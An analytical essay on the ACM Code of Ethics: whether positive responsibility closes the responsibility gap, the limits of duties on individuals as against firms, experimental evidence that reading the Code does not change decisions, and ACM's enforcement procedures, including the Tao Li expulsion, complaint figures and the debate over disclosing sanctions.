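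Gotterbarn and Wolf's practical example is a set of international police intelligence systems that one of them helped develop. The designers attached a reliability tag to every piece of data, kept process logs that people could understand, and linked each change to the user who made it. Gotterbarn and Wolf don't report whether these measures caught any biased inferences, so the example shows only that a team can build in such safeguards from the start.

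The argument is convincing about what developers owe people in advance. In the hiring example, a team that knows about the 8% error rate and launches anyway can't plausibly blame the filter. Logs like those in the police systems would also help with negative responsibility, because investigators could use them to trace a bad decision to the person who made it.

However, positive responsibility probably cannot eliminate the gap as Matthias defined it. A team may follow the Code fully and still release a system that harms someone in a way nobody could have foreseen. The team has met its positive responsibility, but the injured person still has no one to hold to account. Gotterbarn and Wolf's approach would make such cases rarer. For those that remain, society would need another remedy, such as compensation that doesn't depend on fault.

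### Duties on individuals and decisions by firms

A more serious objection is that the people with these duties often don't make the decisions. A developer can find the 8% error rate and propose a repair, but a manager decides whether to delay the launch or pay for 350 hours of checking. Gotterbarn and Wolf themselves wrote that corporate interests now conflict with socially beneficial AI more than in earlier periods of concern about computing.

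Wolf and Flick (2024), in *On the Ethics of Misapplying a Code of Ethics*, explain that the Code applies only to individuals who join ACM, not to companies. They estimated that ACM and the IEEE Computer Society together represent at most half a million computing professionals worldwide. Nobody needs a license to work in computing, so a developer who belongs to neither society has no professional body to answer to.

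Extending the Code to companies would be difficult. Wolf and Flick imagined ACM investigating Alphabet over YouTube's recommendation system and asked who would conduct the interviews, whether employees could speak without fear of their employer, and what penalty would be reasonable. ACM could criticize a company publicly, but large technology companies help pay for its conferences and might retaliate. ACM might also scrutinize its sponsors less than other companies.

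As an alternative, Wolf and Flick tentatively proposed a "name and praise" system, in which a professional society would publicly identify companies that follow good practices and find ways to verify that those practices work. They acknowledged that this has limits too. One fairly clear limit is that the companies that most need to change have the least reason to apply. In June 2024, after that year's two papers, they finished an op-ed on the Code and AI ethics for the International Compliance Association.

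One possible reply is that companies act through people, and section 3 of the Code places duties on leaders. That reply helps when the leader is an ACM member, but the head of recruiting in the hiring example probably isn't. Gogoll (2022) separates ethical problems an engineer can handle from those that belong to business ethics, and doubts that codes give enough guidance even to engineers.

Employees may also prefer not to look for problems. *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, argues that most people at large technology companies don't seem to ask themselves hard questions, and quotes Upton Sinclair on how a salary can stop a man from understanding something. This is one writer's impression, but employees do have a financial incentive not to look.

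Despite this objection, individual advice can still help people speak up. Pancake's article describes a young programmer who read the Code and said they now knew how to answer a boss who repeated a bad request. But whether anyone listens depends on the company, and most of Gotterbarn and Wolf's suggestions for managers also need the company's cooperation.

### Whether reading the Code changes decisions

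The best evidence on this comes from the experiment that Anandayuvaraj reviewed. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill of North Carolina State University published it in 2018 as *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* Their participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

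Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM Code, showed them a short version, and linked to the full text. The students saw the second draft of the 2018 Code because the final version wasn't ready.

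Everyone then responded to 11 short dilemmas, choosing between two actions or answering "unsure". The researchers adapted some from questions programmers had posted online and others from an earlier study of business students. One resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made cars run cleaner during official tests.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma between people who saw the Code and people who didn't, whether they were students or professionals. The result was the same when they counted only students who had opened the Code or spent at least 30 seconds on the background page. On the emissions dilemma, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the Code (43%) chose to build the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't (38%).

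The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. By a rough calculation, researchers comparing groups of 49 and 56 have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. A code that changed one decision in ten would be well worth having, but this experiment would probably have missed its effect. The experiment also measured what people said they would do and didn't let them propose a third option. The researchers cited earlier studies in other fields, which had mixed results. Six found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two found no effect.

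Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018) that keeping a code up to date was admirable, but that the question was now what else could promote ethical behavior. Knowing about a relevant news story may have helped students in the experiment. Nineteen mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when the researchers later asked about news stories, and none of them had chosen to build the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that reviews software research, suggested using such stories as lessons.

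That comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment because the researchers didn't randomly choose which students knew about the scandal. Students who care about ethics may follow such news more closely. Still, the comparison is a reason for COPE to use more real events in its case studies.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested only the text of the Code, not the case studies or Ask an Ethicist, and Proactive CARE didn't come out until 2021. To test Proactive CARE fairly, researchers would give some teams its questions and others only the Code, ask both groups to review a system like the hiring filter, and count how many teams in each group checked the error rates separately.

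Any such test would also depend on whether teams took the exercise seriously. In *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) drew on 70 ethics workshops with technology teams to study why some succeed while participants dismiss others as irrelevant, adversarial or disconnected from their work. They explain the difference mainly by epistemic trust, which broadly means trust in someone as a source of knowledge. Gotterbarn and Wolf made a similar point in 2020, when they advised companies to have line managers coach their staff in ethics because the subject seems less relevant when an outsider teaches it. COPE's planned workshops would face this problem because COPE members would usually be outsiders.

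## How ACM enforces the Code against members

Professionals can ignore COPE's advice, but an ACM member who breaks the Code may face a complaint. The latest full version of the complaint rules that web searches turn up is ACM's *Code of Ethics Enforcement Procedures* as of August 2022, though COPE finished updating them in March 2024. This section therefore describes the 2022 rules, then what later documents show about changes to them.

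### From complaint to appeal

A complainant filled in an online form, identifying the principles at issue and describing the facts in as much detail as possible. Complaints were normally due within 180 days of the alleged violation, but COPE's chair could accept a later one. The chair could also start a case without a complaint.

The chair then reviewed the complaint, with help from other COPE members if necessary, and had sole discretion to reject it. The usual grounds for rejection were too few facts to investigate or good reason to suspect bad faith. The respondent received a copy of the complaint even if the chair rejected it. This was fair to the respondent, but it would often reveal who had complained, which might deter a student or junior employee. However, the rules treated retaliation against people who complained in good faith as inconsistent with the Code.

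If the complaint went ahead, the chair could consult ACM's chief executive and offer the respondent remediation. If the respondent accepted, the case ended. Otherwise, ACM held a preliminary inquiry, which the chief executive could assign to ACM staff or COPE members. They could interview both sides, read documents and consult experts. ACM aimed to finish this stage within six months.

The investigators made a written recommendation, but the chair, again consulting the chief executive, decided whether the respondent had violated the Code. If so, the chair recommended a sanction. The mildest options were a letter of admonishment, counseling and community service. The chair could also recommend a temporary ban from conferences or volunteering, a ban on publishing with ACM, suspension or expulsion.

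A respondent who didn't accept the sanction had a hearing before ACM Council. Council members voted by secret ballot on whether it was more likely than not that the violation had occurred, and whether it showed a lack of integrity or gave other reasonable cause for action. If they found against the respondent, they chose the sanction. Each decision needed the votes of three-fourths of all Council members, so an absence helped the respondent.

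The chair could instead offer a hearing before three Council members chosen at random, where two votes were enough. A respondent who accepted would lose some of the protection of the three-fourths rule.

The respondent then had 30 days to appeal to ACM's president, who attended the Council hearing but took no part in it. The president's decision was final.

Under these rules, COPE's chair could start a case, decide that the respondent had violated the Code and recommend the sanction. A chair with a conflict of interest had to step aside, but the main check on the chair's judgment was the Council hearing.

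### Changes since 2022

The Council hearing may no longer exist. Wolf's report for the year to June 2024 describes COPE members serving on subcommittees that "investigate and decide complaints", all led by the chair. ACM's charter for its Appeals Committee also mentions a COPE "decision subcommittee", which the 2022 rules didn't have. COPE therefore seems to have taken over at least some decisions that the chair or the Council used to make. Neither document mentions the 180-day limit, the "more likely than not" test or the three-fourths vote, so any of these may have changed.

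The appeal stage is better documented. Respondents now appeal to the Appeals Committee instead of the president, and can challenge both the finding and the sanction. They still have 30 days to appeal. An appeal must include new material, or substantive information that might lead to a different decision. The committee aims to decide within 60 days, and its decision is final.

If COPE now investigates and decides most cases itself, the Appeals Committee may be the only outside check on its decisions. The committee's independence would then matter more than the president's did, but the charter doesn't specify who sits on the committee.

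The charter provides for appeals only by people whom ACM has sanctioned, so a complainant who thinks COPE wrongly dismissed a case apparently can't appeal. But in publication cases, both the accused and the claimant can appeal, under rules that ACM updated in April 2025 (ACM, 2025).

### The expulsion of Tao Li

ACM has described one Code enforcement case in detail. On June 11, 2021, ACM Council voted unanimously to expel Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida. Wolf, Gotterbarn and Kirkpatrick (2021) explained the decision in *Upholding ACM's Principles*, a statement in Communications of the ACM.

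ACM and IEEE, the engineering society, had both received complaints about Li's conduct around two computer architecture conferences. In early 2020 they convened a joint committee, which hired professional investigators. The committee then filed a Code complaint against Li, with the investigators' report as evidence. COPE reviewed the evidence and recommended expulsion.

One set of findings concerned a paper that Li's graduate student submitted to a 2019 conference. Li repeatedly gave the student the reviewers' names and scores. He also asked the student to write supportive comments and passed them to reviewers to post as their own, which they did twice. When the student worried that the results were wrong or falsified, Li coerced him into publishing anyway.

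Li had given students his reviewer login for a 2017 conference so that they could download confidential drafts. The investigators also found that he had approached reviewers inappropriately at other conferences. ACM ended his involvement in all its activities and banned him from publishing in its journals and conference proceedings until 2036.

Wolf and colleagues called the evidence "clear and convincing", a stricter standard than the 2022 rules required. They also wrote that Li had tried to obstruct the investigation with false theories and spurious procedural arguments, but they didn't explain what those arguments were, so a reader can't judge them. The statement attributes the recommendation to COPE as a whole and doesn't describe Gotterbarn's part in it.

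The case is a poor guide to how ACM would handle an ordinary complaint. A joint committee of two large societies had paid for a professional investigation before COPE took up the case. Some of the conduct was also several years old, so under the 2022 rules the chair would have had to waive the 180-day limit.

### How many complaints ACM receives

Gotterbarn told Xconomy in 2018 that ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the 1992 version of the Code, but that "It didn't happen a lot." He said that ACM now aimed to start with dialogue, helping people think through their decisions and repair any harm.

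The best figures come from a 2023 Communications of the ACM article by Wolf and four other members of ACM's Committee on Disclosure. They are rough annual numbers, and those for harassment and the Code cover the period since 2018.

| Policy | Complaints a year | Enough to investigate | Who handles them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications policies | About 100 | About 35 | Publications Board |
| Policy Against Harassment | 10–15 | 5–10 | COPE |
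| The Code | 5–10 | 2–5 | COPE |

ACM has about 100,000 members. It receives about 5 to 10 Code complaints a year and investigates about 2 to 5. A table in the article gives 5–10 Code investigations a year, but this is probably the number of complaints.

The publications figure looks too high. New publication complaints peaked at 82 in 2025, according to ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update*, which covers the financial years 2017 to 2025. Even so, publication complaints far outnumber complaints under the Code.

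A low complaint rate doesn't show that members rarely violate the Code. People may not know the procedure exists or may not expect it to help, and the Code only asks members to consider reporting a breach. ACM also dismisses complaints that seem meant to settle a personal disagreement, and it doesn't compensate people who have been harmed.

Investigations are nonetheless a large part of COPE's work. Wolf's report lists one dated meeting of the committee in the year to June 2024 and "dozens" of meetings about complaints, including harassment cases. ACM spent over $125,000 on legal and investigative fees across all its policies in the second half of 2022. A large increase in complaints would therefore be expensive, and it would add to the work of COPE's members, who are volunteers.

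### The dispute over secrecy

Under the 2022 rules, complainants, respondents and witnesses could discuss a case only with a lawyer or immediate family. Breaking this confidentiality could itself violate the Code. ACM could announce that the Council had decided to act against someone, but it generally kept everything else private. Wolf, Gotterbarn and Kirkpatrick could write about Li only because the Council directed COPE to make a public statement.

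ACM first announced the results of the joint investigation on February 8, 2021, without naming anyone. The penalties ranged from warning letters to a 15-year ban. The leaders of SIGARCH, ACM's special interest group on computer architecture, welcomed the penalties but asked why the names were secret and how ACM would enforce the bans. Students had asked them how PhD applicants could find out whether a potential supervisor had been sanctioned.

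In May 2021 SIGCHI, ACM's special interest group on human-computer interaction, described a database of people under sanction that ACM had introduced that spring. Before appointing a volunteer, a conference chair or journal editor searches the database for the person's name. If there is an active sanction, ACM staff check that they have the right person and reply within 48 hours. The chair or editor learns only whether the sanction rules out the appointment, not what the person did or how long the ban lasts.

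In *Where Is the Transparency of the New ACM Violations Database?*, Strohmayer (2022) welcomed the database but criticized how ACM had introduced it. She had experienced harassment in the SIGCHI community and studied similar alert systems for sex workers. She emailed ACM's chief executive with questions and got no answer for almost three months. SIGCHI's president had learned of the database only about a month before her post. Strohmayer argued that ACM should have designed it with its members, particularly survivors of abuse, and not left it to lawyers. The chief executive later answered her questions and blamed the delay on technical problems with email. Strohmayer called their conversation constructive.

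By March 2023, after nearly a year of using the database and almost 400,000 searches, ACM had not found anyone attempting to take a role that a sanction prohibited. The disclosure committee took this as good evidence that people comply voluntarily. That may be right, but few people are under sanction, and a search could miss someone who uses another form of their name. The database also can't help the PhD applicant, who isn't allowed to search it.

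ACM Council formed the disclosure committee in June 2021, with Wolf as chair, to consider how much more ACM should reveal. In March 2023, the committee published the second draft of its disclosure policy for comment. Under this draft, ACM would still keep investigations and minor violations private. In more serious cases, it could inform the respondent's employer and would name the respondent to leaders of the affected community.

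In the committee's hypothetical example, a powerful researcher repeatedly touches a student volunteer at a conference and later tries to kiss her in a taxi. ACM bans him from its conferences and from leadership posts in the special interest group for five years. Under existing practice, ACM would tell only him and the student, and record the ban in the database. Under Draft 2, the leaders of the group and its conferences would also know who he was.

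The case for telling them is that they could then protect other students. The committee also argued that people who never hear about a sanction may assume ACM did nothing. If they saw ACM act, more of them might report misconduct.

The main argument against disclosure is that it can punish people far more than ACM intended. Except in the most severe cases, ACM wants violators to learn from the experience and return to the community. The committee had seen word spread even after confidential disclosures, and had seen communities shun people beyond the official penalty. In some cases, suspicion of an investigation alone had damaged a career.

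A U.S. law firm also advised ACM that "the risk of a defamation claim is significant" under Draft 2. The draft didn't require ACM to name anyone publicly, but people who knew a case might recognize the respondent from the details. The firm added that ACM could already disclose information in cases of serious harm. On ACM's discussion site, one commenter wanted to delete a clause that allowed exceptions to the policy, partly because it might increase the legal risk.

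The law firm's point about existing powers is persuasive for a case like Li's, where the Council could and did go public. But ACM named only one member of the peer review ring that the investigation uncovered. It sanctioned the others and informed some of their employers. Under Draft 2, it would also have identified them to leaders in their field. Draft 2 would therefore have made the most difference in cases that were serious but not serious enough for a public expulsion.

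Another, much less risky part of Draft 2 would have required ACM to publish the number of complaints of each type, their outcomes, and short descriptions of the more serious violations. ACM now publishes this kind of information about publication complaints, but searches found no equivalent for complaints under the Code.

It is unclear what happened to Draft 2. The committee planned to take any unresolved issues to the Council in June 2023. Wolf's report lists the consultation as finished in March 2024, the same month as the enforcement update, but doesn't record a decision. ACM still calls the policy a draft on its discussion site, and searches found no adopted version. ACM may have dropped it or moved parts of it into the updated enforcement policy.

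### Harmful products and people outside ACM

Searches found no published ACM sanction against anyone for building or releasing a harmful product. Li's case was about peer review. The disclosure committee's table of complaints gives only one example of a Code violation, a conflict of interest at a non-ACM venue. Most Code cases are confidential, so ACM may have sanctioned someone over a product without announcing it.

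The ten anonymous examples in ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* all involve publishing misconduct. The longest ban, 25 years, went to a conference organizer in a case where organizers had added citations of their own work to other people's papers. In the one example involving generative AI, students used it to generate a reference list and didn't check that the references were valid. ACM barred their professor from contributing to its publications and conferences for a year for failing to oversee the work.

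The hiring filter from the earlier example shows why a case about a product would be difficult. Suppose the team's leader is an ACM member who launched the filter knowing that it wrongly rejected 8% of applicants who had trained abroad. A rejected applicant would probably not know that rate, because the company holds the data, and might learn of it only after the 180-day deadline. The chair could waive the deadline, but the 2022 rules gave ACM no way to make the company hand over its test results.

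Under the 2022 rules, the chair and chief executive could also refuse any complaint, including one in which another organization had a more substantial interest or one already under legal action or government investigation. They could instead wait for those proceedings to finish. This is sensible for a society with few investigators, since a court can compel evidence and award damages. But serious harm from a product is likely to attract lawsuits or regulators, so ACM would have a reason to decline many of the most important cases.

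Even a successful complaint might have little effect on the team leader. A ban from publishing and conferences can badly damage an academic's career, but a developer who neither publishes nor attends conferences would lose little. A member who doesn't want to face a hearing may be able to leave ACM and keep working.

The Code doesn't bind companies or non-members, so in a real case like Blocker Plus or Q Industries, ACM could act only against employees who were ACM members. By June 2024, COPE had spent the whole $5,000 budget for its study of how the Code might apply to non-members, and the study was still under way.

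ACM has some power over outsiders at its own events. Its harassment policy covers everyone who attends, and Gotterbarn suggested to Xconomy that ACM might not invite back an organization that let an employee keep bullying people at a conference. ACM can do this because it decides who attends, but it has no similar control over the software a company sells.
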